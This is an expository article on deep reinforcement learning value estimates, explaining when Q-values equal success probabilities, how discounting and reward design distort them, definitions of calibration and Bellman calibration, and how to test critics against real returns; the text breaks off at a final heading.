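# Are the value estimates of deep reinforcement learning agents calibrated, and can explanations rely on them?

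## What a value estimate is, and when it is a probability

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Many agents estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network produces these estimates. The agent uses them primarily to choose actions. Researchers have also tried to turn them into explanations for the people who work alongside the agent, and the exact size of the estimates matters more for that purpose.

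*Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) proposes that household robots explain their actions by giving a probability of success. A person who asks why the robot went left learns little from being told that going left had a Q-value (the agent's estimate for one action) of −0.181. They would prefer to hear that going left has "a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal successfully". Both figures are illustrative, but one of the paper's methods does convert a Q-value into a chance of success, using a logarithmic formula. In a small test with a physical robot, a Q-value of 0.744 for moving right became a 95.8% probability of reaching the table. Whether to believe such a percentage depends first on whether a Q-value is the kind of quantity that can be expressed as a probability, and then on whether its magnitude is accurate.

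### Values and Q-values

The test used a copy of a simulated task with six rooms. The robot starts in room 0 and has to find a table in room 5. Two routes lead there, and each of the four rooms on the way has an exit through which the robot can leave the floor but not return. The robot's current room is the *state*, $s$. Its *actions*, $a$, are to take the left door, take the right door or stay. The *reward*, $r$, is 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving the floor. A *policy*, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance.

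The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with less weight on later ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. Cruz and colleagues set it to 0.9. Because the environment and the policy may both involve chance, the same state can lead to different returns on different runs, and the value of a state is the average over them:

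$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a].$$

The second formula defines the Q-value: the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

The subscript names the policy because the same state can have a different value under a different policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives a small example. Three cells lie in a column, with a dead end above them and a goal below. The agent moves up or down. Entering the goal earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The best policy is to go down every time, which gives the middle cell a value of 1 with no discount ($\gamma = 1$). The overview does not work out the value for an agent that flips a coin at each step, but such an agent reaches the goal from the middle cell half the time, so the value is 0.5.

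A star marks the values of the best possible policy: $Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi Q_\pi(s,a)$. A percentage derived from $Q^*$ would describe how a perfect agent would fare from here. The listener presumably wants to know how this robot would fare, and it is either still learning or stopped before its policy was perfect. The percentage should therefore come from $Q_\pi$, where $\pi$ is the robot's own policy.

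### How an agent learns its values

The plainest method is to run the policy from a state many times and average the returns. This is Monte Carlo estimation. It has no built-in bias, but single returns vary a great deal, and each run has to finish before it can contribute anything. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait. After one step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it moves the old estimate a little towards a target made of that reward and the estimate for the next state:

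$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,].$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves toward the target, and the term in brackets is the temporal-difference error. This kind of update is called *bootstrapping* because the target contains an estimate.

Q-learning applies the same idea to actions, and puts the best-looking next action into the target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,].$$

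Suppose the agent in the column steps down from the middle cell, where its estimate for that action is 0.5. The reward is 0. In the bottom cell, the higher of the two action estimates is 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so the error is 0.4, and a learning rate of 0.3 raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.62.

*Reinforcement Learning* traces a run of this kind in which all estimates start at zero and the learning rate is 1. In the first episode the agent reaches the goal by chance, and the estimate for stepping down from the bottom cell becomes 1. In the second episode the middle cell's estimate becomes 0.9, and in the third the top cell's becomes 0.81. The first of these estimates came directly from a reward, and the other two came from estimates further down the column. This causes no error here because those lower estimates were correct.

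The maximum in the target also determines which policy's value the agent learns. Q-learning estimates $Q^*$, whatever policy the agent follows while it gathers experience. SARSA, a related method, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next, so it estimates the value of the current policy, including its exploratory actions. Cruz and colleagues used SARSA for the six rooms and a deep form of Q-learning for a second task, in which a robot arm sorts objects, so their two sets of percentages are based on different quantities.

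If the agent can store one number per state and action, keeps trying every pair, and lowers its learning rate suitably, Q-learning provably converges to $Q^*$. Such a table is infeasible when the state is a camera image, so a neural network has to replace it. The best-known design is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes a network that takes the last four frames of an Atari game and outputs one value for each action. The convergence proof for tables does not carry over to such networks. Because the network also produces its own training targets, each change to its parameters shifts those targets, and the estimates can diverge. To counter this, DQN computes targets with a frozen copy of the network that it updates only occasionally, and it trains on random samples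 from a memory of past steps instead of on the latest step alone.

An actor-critic agent has an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. In the simplest version, the critic learns by the temporal-difference update, and the actor learns from the critic's error. If a step turns out better than the critic estimated, the actor makes that action more likely, and if worse, less likely. The critic is supposed to estimate values for the actor's current policy, but that policy keeps changing, so a critic that learns slowly estimates values for an earlier one. The overview therefore recommends that the critic learn faster than the actor.

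### When a value equals a chance of success

Take a task that ends in success or failure. Let the reward be 1 on the step that reaches the goal and 0 on every other step, set $\gamma = 1$, and hold the policy fixed. A single run then has a return of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it does not. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the expected return is $1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1-p) = p$. So

$$V_\pi(s) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid s, \pi),$$

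and the same holds for $Q_\pi(s,a)$ if the agent begins with $a$.

*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) states this as a proposition. Its robot system searches through possible sequences of subgoals and needs a score for each that it can treat as the chance of success. The proposition also requires that the state contain everything about the past that bears on the future, and that the episode end the first time the robot reaches either the goal or failure. A run that never reaches the goal earns 0 and counts as a failure, even if nothing went visibly wrong. The equality holds for the true value, but a network's estimate of that value may still be inaccurate.

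Few agents train under these conditions, and each departure has its own effect.

Discounting is the most common reason a value is not a probability of success. A success on step $N$ contributes $\gamma^{N-1}$ instead of 1. In the column of cells with $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy reaches the goal every time, yet the Q-values for going down are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The coin-flipping agent's value in the middle cell drops from 0.5 to about 0.38. In the six rooms, the table is three moves from the start, so a robot that always reached it by the shortest route would have a Q-value of 0.81 at the start. Discounting lowers values more in longer tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, certain success on the hundredth step has a value of 0.37.

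No single correction factor can undo this shrinkage, because it depends on how long success takes. It can even reverse the order of two actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action that is certain to succeed on the eighth step has a value of 0.48, and one that succeeds at once with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails has a value of 0.6. An agent that maximises discounted return therefore chooses the second action, although it is less likely to succeed. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) gives a related example for tasks in which the agent must keep returning to a goal state. One action brings an average reward of one half. The other brings an average of 1 with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise leads into a state with no way out. For any $\alpha$ between one half and 1, with $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the policy with the highest discounted reward takes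 the second action, although the first is more likely to fulfil the task. The paper's remedy is to stop discounting the time between visits to the goal.

A discounted value can still be a probability, but of a different event. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the value is then the probability of reaching the goal before a random interruption, which has a 10% chance of occurring after each step when $\gamma = 0.9$. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) multiplies the goal reward by $1-\gamma$, which makes the value the probability that the agent is at the goal at a randomly drawn future moment, with nearer moments more likely to be drawn. Neither probability is what a person understands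 by "chance of reaching the table".

A penalty for failure changes how values correspond to probabilities. With +1 for success, −1 for failure and no discount, the value is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so an even chance of success has a value of 0, and a Q-value of −0.181 would correspond to a success probability of 41%. Anyone who knows the reward rule can convert these values back to probabilities, provided every run ends in success or failure. A penalty for each step prevents this conversion. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a robot model whose reward is −1 for every step before the last, 0 for a final success and a large negative constant for a final failure. Its value function predicts minus the number of steps to success, with much lower values for failed episodes. If the constant were −1,000, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, a value of −100 could mean certain success in 100 steps,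 or an average of 50 steps with a 5% risk of failure.

Intermediate rewards can make a value even less informative about the probability of success. In the sorting task of Cruz and colleagues, the arm earns 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, for a total of 3. A wrongly sorted object incurs a penalty of 1 and ends the episode. Ignoring the discount and the small penalty for slowness, an arm that always sorts five objects and misplaces the sixth has a value of $5 \times 0.4 - 1 = 1$. An arm that finishes the job half the time and otherwise misplaces the first object has a value of $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. The two arms have the same value, but their success probabilities are 0 and 50%. The paper does not discuss this example, but it follows from the reward rule.

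### Why wrong magnitudes can still guide good actions

None of this necessarily makes the agent worse at its task, because it only has to find the largest Q-value in a state to pick the best action there. In the middle cell with $\gamma = 0.9$, going down has a Q-value of 0.9 and going up has 0.73, and down is still larger if both are multiplied by ten or increased by 50. Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise note that if values are uniformly too high, the preferences between actions don't change and there is no reason to expect a worse policy. Designers use this freedom in potential-based reward shaping, where they add rewards that steer the agent towards promising states. These rewards shift all the Q-values of a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Correct probabilities, however, can be useless for choosing actions. With $\gamma = 1$, the best policy's Q-values in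 the middle cell are 1 for both going down and going up, since an agent that goes up can always turn round. Both are exact chances of success, but they give the agent no reason to head for the goal, which is one motive for discounting.

So a high score in a game or a factory is weak evidence that the agent's value estimates are the right size. It is better evidence that they are in the right order, but order alone does not always determine how an agent acts. Some agents choose at random, with probabilities that grow with the Q-values, as the robot in the six rooms did during training. With that robot's settings, Q-values of 0.81 and 0.73 would lead to the better action 58% of the time, and values ten times as large would lead to it 96% of the time. Errors that differ between actions are more serious. If the estimate for going up from the middle cell is 0.2 too high, the agent walks away from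 the goal. Bootstrapping then spreads the error to the targets for neighbouring cells. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN's estimates were far too high in some Atari games and that this led to poorer policies.

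## What it means for a value estimate to be calibrated

Value estimates are *calibrated* if, at every level of the estimate, they match the average of the outcomes that follow. A single run reveals little about whether an estimate is right. If a robot estimates its chance of reaching the table at 0.7 and then fails, the estimate may still have been right, because an agent with a true chance of 0.7 fails in three runs out of ten. The usual test, long used in weather forecasting and medicine, is to collect many cases with the same estimate and compare it with their average outcome.

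For a critic whose estimate for state $S$ is $\hat V(S)$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,G \mid \hat V(S) = q\,] = q \quad \text{for every value } q \text{ that the critic outputs.}$$

Here $S$ is a state drawn at random from some collection of states, and $G$ is the return of a run that starts there and follows the policy. For Q-values the condition is the same, with pairs of state and action in place of states. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, extend the theory from yes-or-no events to outcomes of any size, and describe a calibrated forecast as one that people can take at face value. A robot that explains itself in percentages needs exactly this. (The training method Cal-QL uses the word differently, for estimates that do not fall below the value of a reference policy.)

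### Properties that resemble calibration

Suppose a robot starts equally often from four places, and its chances of reaching the goal from them are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Six imaginary critics predict these chances:

| Critic | Predictions | Average bias | Miscalibration | Resolution | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Coarse | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
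| Constant | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Too high | 1.0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Too extreme | 1.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| Reversed | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The last three columns follow a decomposition that Gneiting and Resin revisit. The mean squared error between predictions and outcomes equals miscalibration, minus resolution, plus the variance of the outcomes, which is 0.25 here regardless of the critic's predictions. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each prediction and the average outcome of all cases with that prediction. Resolution, which Gneiting and Resin call discrimination, is the average squared gap between those average outcomes and the overall average.

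Five of the six critics have no average bias, but two of those five are badly or moderately miscalibrated. A critic can have no average bias even if it is wrong at every level of its estimate, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Accuracy in each state is a much stronger property than calibration. The coarse critic is off by 0.1 in every state, yet the robot succeeds in 80% of the cases where the critic predicts 0.8.

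The constant critic is perfectly calibrated because it predicts the average success rate from every place, and the robot does succeed at that rate overall. But its predictions can't help someone choose between starting from the first place and the fourth. Some critics trained alongside language models come close to predicting the same value everywhere. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) make the same point about networks that predict an environment's next state in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A network that gives every transition the same average probability may be calibrated, but it is useless.

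A critic can also have full resolution and be miscalibrated. The critic that is always 0.1 too high ranks the four places correctly, but its squared error equals that of the coarse critic, so we cannot tell from a single error score which fault a critic has. The constant error is easy to repair by subtracting 0.1, whereas the coarse critic has lost the distinction between 0.9 and 0.7.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which other researchers had tested on two million patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model with the slightly better score overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men for intervention, while the well-calibrated model would select 110.

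Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration. *Mean* calibration is the absence of average bias. *Weak* calibration also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too close to the average overall. The fifth critic in the table fails this requirement. *Moderate* calibration is the definition used here. *Strong* calibration, which they call utopic, requires the correct probability for every combination of inputs. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* adds that each level implies the weaker ones.

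Calibration also does not guarantee that a critic ranks the actions within a state correctly, which an agent needs to choose the best one. Suppose a critic predicts the chance of success for going left or right in two rooms. In the kitchen, it predicts 0.5 for left and 0.6 for right, but the true chances are 0.5 and 0.4. In the hall, it predicts 0.6 for left and 0.9 for right, and the true chances are 0.8 and 0.9. If all four pairs of room and action are equally common, the critic is calibrated, because the two pairs with a prediction of 0.6 succeed 40% and 80% of the time, which averages to 60%, and the other two predictions are exact. But an agent that picks the action with the higher prediction goes right in the kitchen, where left is better.

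### Uncertainty about the estimate

An estimate of 0.5 can mean that the agent knows the outcome is a coin flip, or that it has hardly any experience of the state. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment and remains however much the agent learns, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limited data. In their small test environment, a path along a windy cliff returns 4.8 on average and a safe path always returns 4. An agent may know both numbers exactly and still be unable to predict whether the wind will knock it off the cliff on a given attempt.

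Clements and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between two networks trained on the same task. Agreement between the networks does not establish calibration, since both may have learned from the same faulty targets. Clements and colleagues also point out that, with bootstrapping, their measure captures uncertainty about the one-step target, not the whole return. A critic can also be calibrated without having learned anything about individual states. The constant critic gives all four places the same value, and its predictions still match the average outcome.

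### Bellman calibration

Real returns can be hard to observe because runs may be long and the available data may come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) therefore replaces the return with a quantity that can be observed after one step.

They start from the *Bellman equation*, which the true values satisfy in every state: the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state after it. To test a critic against this equation in each state separately is hard when there are very many states. Van der Laan and Kallus ask only that it hold on average among states with the same prediction:

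$$\hat V(S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R + \gamma \hat V(S') \mid \hat V(S)\,].$$

A critic with this property is *Bellman calibrated*. The true value function is Bellman calibrated because it satisfies the Bellman equation in every state, and therefore also on average over any group of states. If $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, and the condition becomes ordinary calibration against that reward.

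Their measure of how far a critic falls short is

$$\mathrm{Cal}(\hat V) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R + \gamma \hat V(S') - \hat V(S) \mid \hat V(S)\,]\big)^2\Big]}.$$

The inner expectation is the average gap between target and prediction in one group. The outer expectation averages the squared gaps over groups, weighted by group size. Suppose half the states have a prediction of 0.5 and an average target of 0.6, and the other half have a prediction of 0.8 and an average target of 0.8. The error is then $\sqrt{(0.1^2 + 0)/2}$, or about 0.07. Opposite errors within a group cancel because the gaps are averaged before they are squared.

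### How far Bellman calibration limits the value error

Van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound that connects this measure to accuracy. With $V_\pi$ for the true values and $\|\cdot\|$ for the root-mean-square over the chosen collection of states,

$$\|\hat V - V_\pi\| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathrm{Cal}(\hat V) + \min_\theta \|\theta(\hat V) - V_\pi\|\Big).$$

The minimum runs over all functions $\theta$ that take the critic's prediction and return another number. It is called the *refinement error*, and it is the error of the best predictor whose only information about the state is the critic's prediction. The critic in the table that is always 0.1 too high has a refinement error of 0, since subtracting 0.1 corrects it. The reversed critic also has a refinement error of 0, because a function can swap 0.1 and 0.9. The refinement error is 0.1 for the coarse critic and 0.32 for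 the constant critic, which is the full spread of the true chances.

*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) shows how large this remainder can be. If the true value is the sum of two parts that vary independently, and the critic captures only one, then grouping states by prediction reveals nothing about the other part, however simple it is. In a simulation of customer promotions, grouping states by a neural network's predictions reduced the spread of its errors by 36%, while grouping them with a separate model of the errors reduced it by 64%. In three simulated locomotion tasks, Iterated Bellman Calibration, the repair procedure of van der Laan and Kallus, increased the average error.

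The other limitation is the factor in front of the brackets. $C$ is at least 1. It equals 1 if the policy, started from the chosen collection of states, keeps visiting states in the same proportions, and it grows if runs drift towards states that are rare in the collection. The term $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, and the bound does not apply without discounting.

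A simple example reaches this factor, so it is not just an artefact of a cautious proof. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) considers a critic whose estimates are all too high by 1. This raises the left side of the Bellman equation by 1 and the right side by $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the two sides differ by only 0.01. The gap is the same in every group of states, so the Bellman calibration error is also 0.01, a hundredth of the value error. A one-step test is therefore least sensitive to a shift of the whole scale, which is the mistake that matters most for a stated percentage.

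Fujimoto and colleagues also found the discrepancy in trained networks. On standard benchmarks, a method that directly minimises the Bellman error had a lower Bellman error but a higher value error than an iterative method, even when the data came from the policy whose value they were estimating. They measured the Bellman error of individual state-action pairs, which is a stricter test than Bellman calibration.

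### A critic that passes the Bellman test and mispredicts returns

A value estimate can be Bellman calibrated without being calibrated to returns, as an example with four states shows. Van der Laan and Kallus do not give this example, but it follows from their definition. Half of all runs start in state A and move to X, the other half start in B and move to Y, and rewards are not discounted.

| State | Reward on leaving | Next state | Prediction | Reward plus next prediction | Real return |
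|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| B | 0 | Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X | 1 | end | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | end | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The critic cannot distinguish X from Y, so it predicts their average, 0.5, for both. Only state A has a prediction of 0.6, and its target is also 0.6. States B, X and Y have a prediction of 0.5, and their targets average 0.5, so every group passes the calibration test.

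The returns look quite different. A prediction of 0.6 precedes a return of 1.1, and a prediction of 0.5 precedes an average return of one third. X and Y share a prediction, but the states that lead to them have different predictions. The comparison for A uses the critic's 0.5 as the value of X alone, but 0.5 is correct only for X and Y together. This error comes from bootstrapping, because the test relies on the same estimates it is supposed to check.

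The problem remains under discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, predictions of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B pass the test, although the real returns are 1 and 0. The critic's Bellman calibration error is zero, but its root-mean-square error over the four states is 0.48, which is larger than its refinement error of 0.35. The factor in the bound therefore has to multiply the refinement error too.

Calibration to returns does not imply Bellman calibration either. If the critic predicted 1.1 for A and 0 for B, both correct, and kept 0.5 for X and Y, its predictions would match the average returns in every group. It would still fail the Bellman test at A, where the target would remain 0.6. Bellman calibration is weaker than the Bellman equation, but Bellman calibration and calibration to returns are independent, since neither implies the other. A robot's value estimates must be calibrated to returns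 to justify reporting them as percentages.

### Calibrated for what

Calibration is defined for a particular policy, set of states, reward and discount factor, so a critic that is calibrated for one choice of these may be badly miscalibrated for another.

A state's value depends on the policy, as in the column of cells. If a robot explores at random during training and then stops, its policy has changed, so value estimates that matched its returns in training may be too low afterwards. Van der Laan and Kallus distinguish throughout between the policy that gathers the data and the policy whose value the critic should estimate.

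The collection of states determines which cases go into each average. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease fitted to patients from 18 centres, 31% of whom had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% of the patients had it, yet the model's risk estimates were too high and too extreme.

For agents the collection can change without any change of place. Take a task in which the robot succeeds half the time, and let success take two steps and failure eight. A constant prediction of 0.5 is calibrated at the start of a run. Of all the moments at which someone might ask the robot for its chances, however, only two in ten belong to successful runs, so over those moments the calibrated constant is 0.2. (The prediction of 0.5 passes the Bellman test over all of them, since it agrees with itself at every step before the last, and the last steps average 0.5.)

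Calibration also depends on whether we count all available actions or only those the agent chooses. The critic in the kitchen and hall example was calibrated over all four pairs of room and action, but the agent goes right in both rooms. Among the actions the agent takes, the critic predicts 0.6 only in the kitchen, where going right succeeds 40% of the time. An explanation usually concerns the action the agent chose, so calibration over all available actions is not enough.

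Some states may be missing from the data. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example in which every reward is zero and the dataset contains a single transition. If the critic predicts 10 for the first state and $10/\gamma$ for the next, the Bellman equation holds exactly on all the data, but the estimate for the first state is wrong by 10. The equation would still hold with any other number in place of 10, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

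Value estimates can also be miscalibrated because the reward units have changed, which is easy to overlook. In one simulation, van der Laan and Kallus train a critic on old rewards and then change the rewards to 2 plus 1.5 times the old ones. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ in a task that never ends, a state once worth 4 is now worth $1.5 \times 4 + 2/(1-0.9) = 26$. The best actions stay the same, but the magnitudes of the critic's estimates are all wrong.

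The prediction and the return must use the same discount factor, so a critic calibrated for discounted returns is not necessarily calibrated for success. Training can also shorten the effective horizon even if $\gamma$ stays the same. For example, Van der Laan and Kallus stop one learner after four rounds of bootstrapping in a task with 120 steps and $\gamma = 0.985$. If each step earned a reward of 1 and the estimates started from zero, four rounds would give a value of about 3.9, while the discounted return would be about 56.

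### Calibration of a whole distribution

The two sorting arms of the previous section both have a value of 1. One always ends with a return of 1, and the other ends with 3 or −1 equally often. A critic that predicts 1 for both is calibrated, but its predictions don't show that the second arm's return is −1 half the time. *Distributional* reinforcement learning trains the agent to predict the probability of each possible return instead of the average alone. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) describes a common version, in which the agent learns a set of quantiles, such as the level below which 10% of returns should fall. One can use these quantiles to estimate the variance of the return or the chance that it ends up below some threshold.

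The strongest notion of calibration that Gneiting and Resin set out for such a prediction is *auto-calibration*, which means that among all cases with the same predicted distribution, the real outcomes follow that distribution. An auto-calibrated prediction also has a calibrated mean, but the mean can be calibrated even when the rest of the distribution is not. If an agent predicted a return of exactly 1 for the second arm, its mean would be right, but its distribution would exclude every return the arm can actually give.

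A more popular check tests whether outcomes fall below each predicted quantile as often as they should across all cases. If they do, an 80% interval contains the return 80% of the time. Like average bias, this check can hide errors that cancel out. For example, if 80% intervals contain every return in easy states and 60% of returns in equally common hard states, their coverage is right overall but wrong in both kinds of state. Gneiting and Resin also construct a forecast that passes this check at every quantile even though its mean is miscalibrated.

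When a value is a success probability, these distinctions disappear because the return is either 1 or 0, so this probability determines the whole distribution. Discounting restores them, since the return then also depends on when the robot succeeds.

Agents that learn quantiles may not learn calibrated ones. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* that even with finitely many states, quantile temporal-difference learning converges to a distribution that may not be the true one. The interval between the learned 5% and 95% quantiles may therefore contain far fewer than 90% of real returns. With neural networks, the result also depends on how well the network can represent the distribution.

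The learned quantiles are also estimated from finite data, so they have epistemic uncertainty of their own. According to *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), understanding of this sampling error is still limited. A confidence interval that is valid at a time fixed in advance may also become invalid if someone watches the training and chooses when to report, according to *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

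## How to check value estimates against real returns

The most direct way to test a critic is to let the agent act and compare what it obtains with what the critic predicted:

1. Freeze the policy and the critic, so that neither changes during the test.
2. Start new runs from the kinds of states in which people will read the estimates.
3. At every step, record the critic's prediction for the action the agent takes.
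4. Let each run continue to its real end.
5. Work backwards from the last step to get the discounted return from each recorded state, with the same rewards and discount factor as in training.
6. Group the records by predicted value, and plot each group's mean return against its mean prediction.

Statisticians call this plot a reliability diagram. If the critic is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. Points below the diagonal mean the predictions are too high. Malik and colleagues recommend drawing these curves from data that was not used to train the model or correct it later, because only fresh data can reveal overfitting.

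### Four measures on ten runs

As a made-up example, suppose a critic predicts the chance of success at the start of each of ten runs. Success earns 1, failure earns 0, and there is no discount.

| Run | Prediction | Return | Prediction minus return | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
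| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.01 |

*Signed bias* is the average difference between prediction and return, which is +0.05 here. Returns often grow a great deal during training, so the same bias can be large early on and negligible later. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, therefore use a *normalised bias*:

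$$\frac{\hat Q(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,a)}{\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,Q_\pi(\bar s,\bar a)\,]\,\big|}$$

The denominator is the average value over the state-action pairs that the current policy visits. In the table, the average return is 0.5, so the average normalised bias is 0.1, which means the predictions are 10% too high overall.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and a yes-or-no outcome. This critic's score is 0.269. A critic that always predicted 0.5 would score 0.25, and one that always predicted the overall success rate would score 0.25 or lower, so this critic does worse than both.

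The *expected calibration error* groups cases into bins by prediction and averages the absolute gap between mean prediction and mean return in each bin, weighted by the number of cases. With two bins, the five runs with the highest predictions have a mean prediction of 0.9 and a success rate of 0.6, while the other five have a mean prediction of 0.2 and a success rate of 0.4. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, so the error is 0.25. The signed bias was only 0.05 because the underestimate in the lower bin offsets most of the overestimate in the upper bin.

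The measured error depends heavily on the choice of bins. It is 0.05 with all ten runs in a single bin and 0.39 with a separate bin for each run. A reported error therefore means little without the number of bins and the number of cases in each. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (2022) tests a method for predicting how likely an agent's behaviour is to reach a target chosen by the user. With 30 bins of equal width, the method's expected calibration error was 0.013 in the game StarCraft 2 and 0.004 in a simulated task called Tamarisk. In their simulations, van der Laan and Kallus instead divided samples of 50,000 transitions into 50 equally filled bins of about 1,000 each.

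Chen and colleagues also report how much the bias varies between state-action pairs. They argue that this spread matters as much as the average, because a uniform bias does not change which action looks best. They compared their method, REDQ, which trains ten critics together, with two simpler methods on simulated movement tasks. One simpler method had an average bias slightly closer to zero than REDQ's on the four-legged Ant, and the other did on the two-legged Humanoid. In both cases the simpler method's bias was less uniform than REDQ's, and its agent performed worse.

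### How many runs a test needs

The simplest test uses one return per recorded state. This is enough to test calibration because the noise in single returns averages out within each group of similar predictions. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses single returns to track the signed error of critics for teams of agents in StarCraft battles.

To find out whether the estimate for one particular state is right, one has to return to that state and run the policy from it many times. These Monte Carlo continuations need a simulator that can save and restore its state, or a task that is easy to resume, as in some benchmarks of language-model critics. If the true chance of success is $p$, the success rate over $K$ continuations has a standard error of

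$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.11 for 20 continuations and 0.03 for 256. With 20, a measured rate of 0.5 is compatible with any true chance from about 0.3 to 0.7. That is enough to show that a critic predicting 0.95 is wrong, but not one predicting 0.6. A standard error of 0.01 would take 2,500 continuations. Returns that aren't limited to 0 and 1 can vary more. For an arm whose return is 3 or −1 with equal probability, the standard deviation is 2, so 20 continuations give a standard error of 0.45.

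The formula also applies to a group of independent runs with the same chance of success. With only five runs in each half of the table, the standard error is about 0.22, so gaps of 0.3 and 0.2 could easily be luck. The expected calibration error obscures this problem because it takes absolute values, so noise can only raise it. A perfectly calibrated critic that predicted 0.5 for 20 coin flips would still have an average gap of 0.09.

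Estimating the spread of the bias from single returns has a similar weakness. If a coin flip returns 0 or 1, a critic that correctly predicts 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time, so the measured spread is 0.5 although the true bias is zero in every state. In a noisy task, part of the spread that Chen and colleagues measure must therefore come from the returns. Repeated continuations from the same state can separate this noise from the critic's error.

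Successive states in one run are not independent cases. If a robot records 400 predictions during a run that ends in failure, all 400 share that outcome. The number of runs, not the number of predictions, limits the precision of the check, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole runs.

### When prediction and return measure different things

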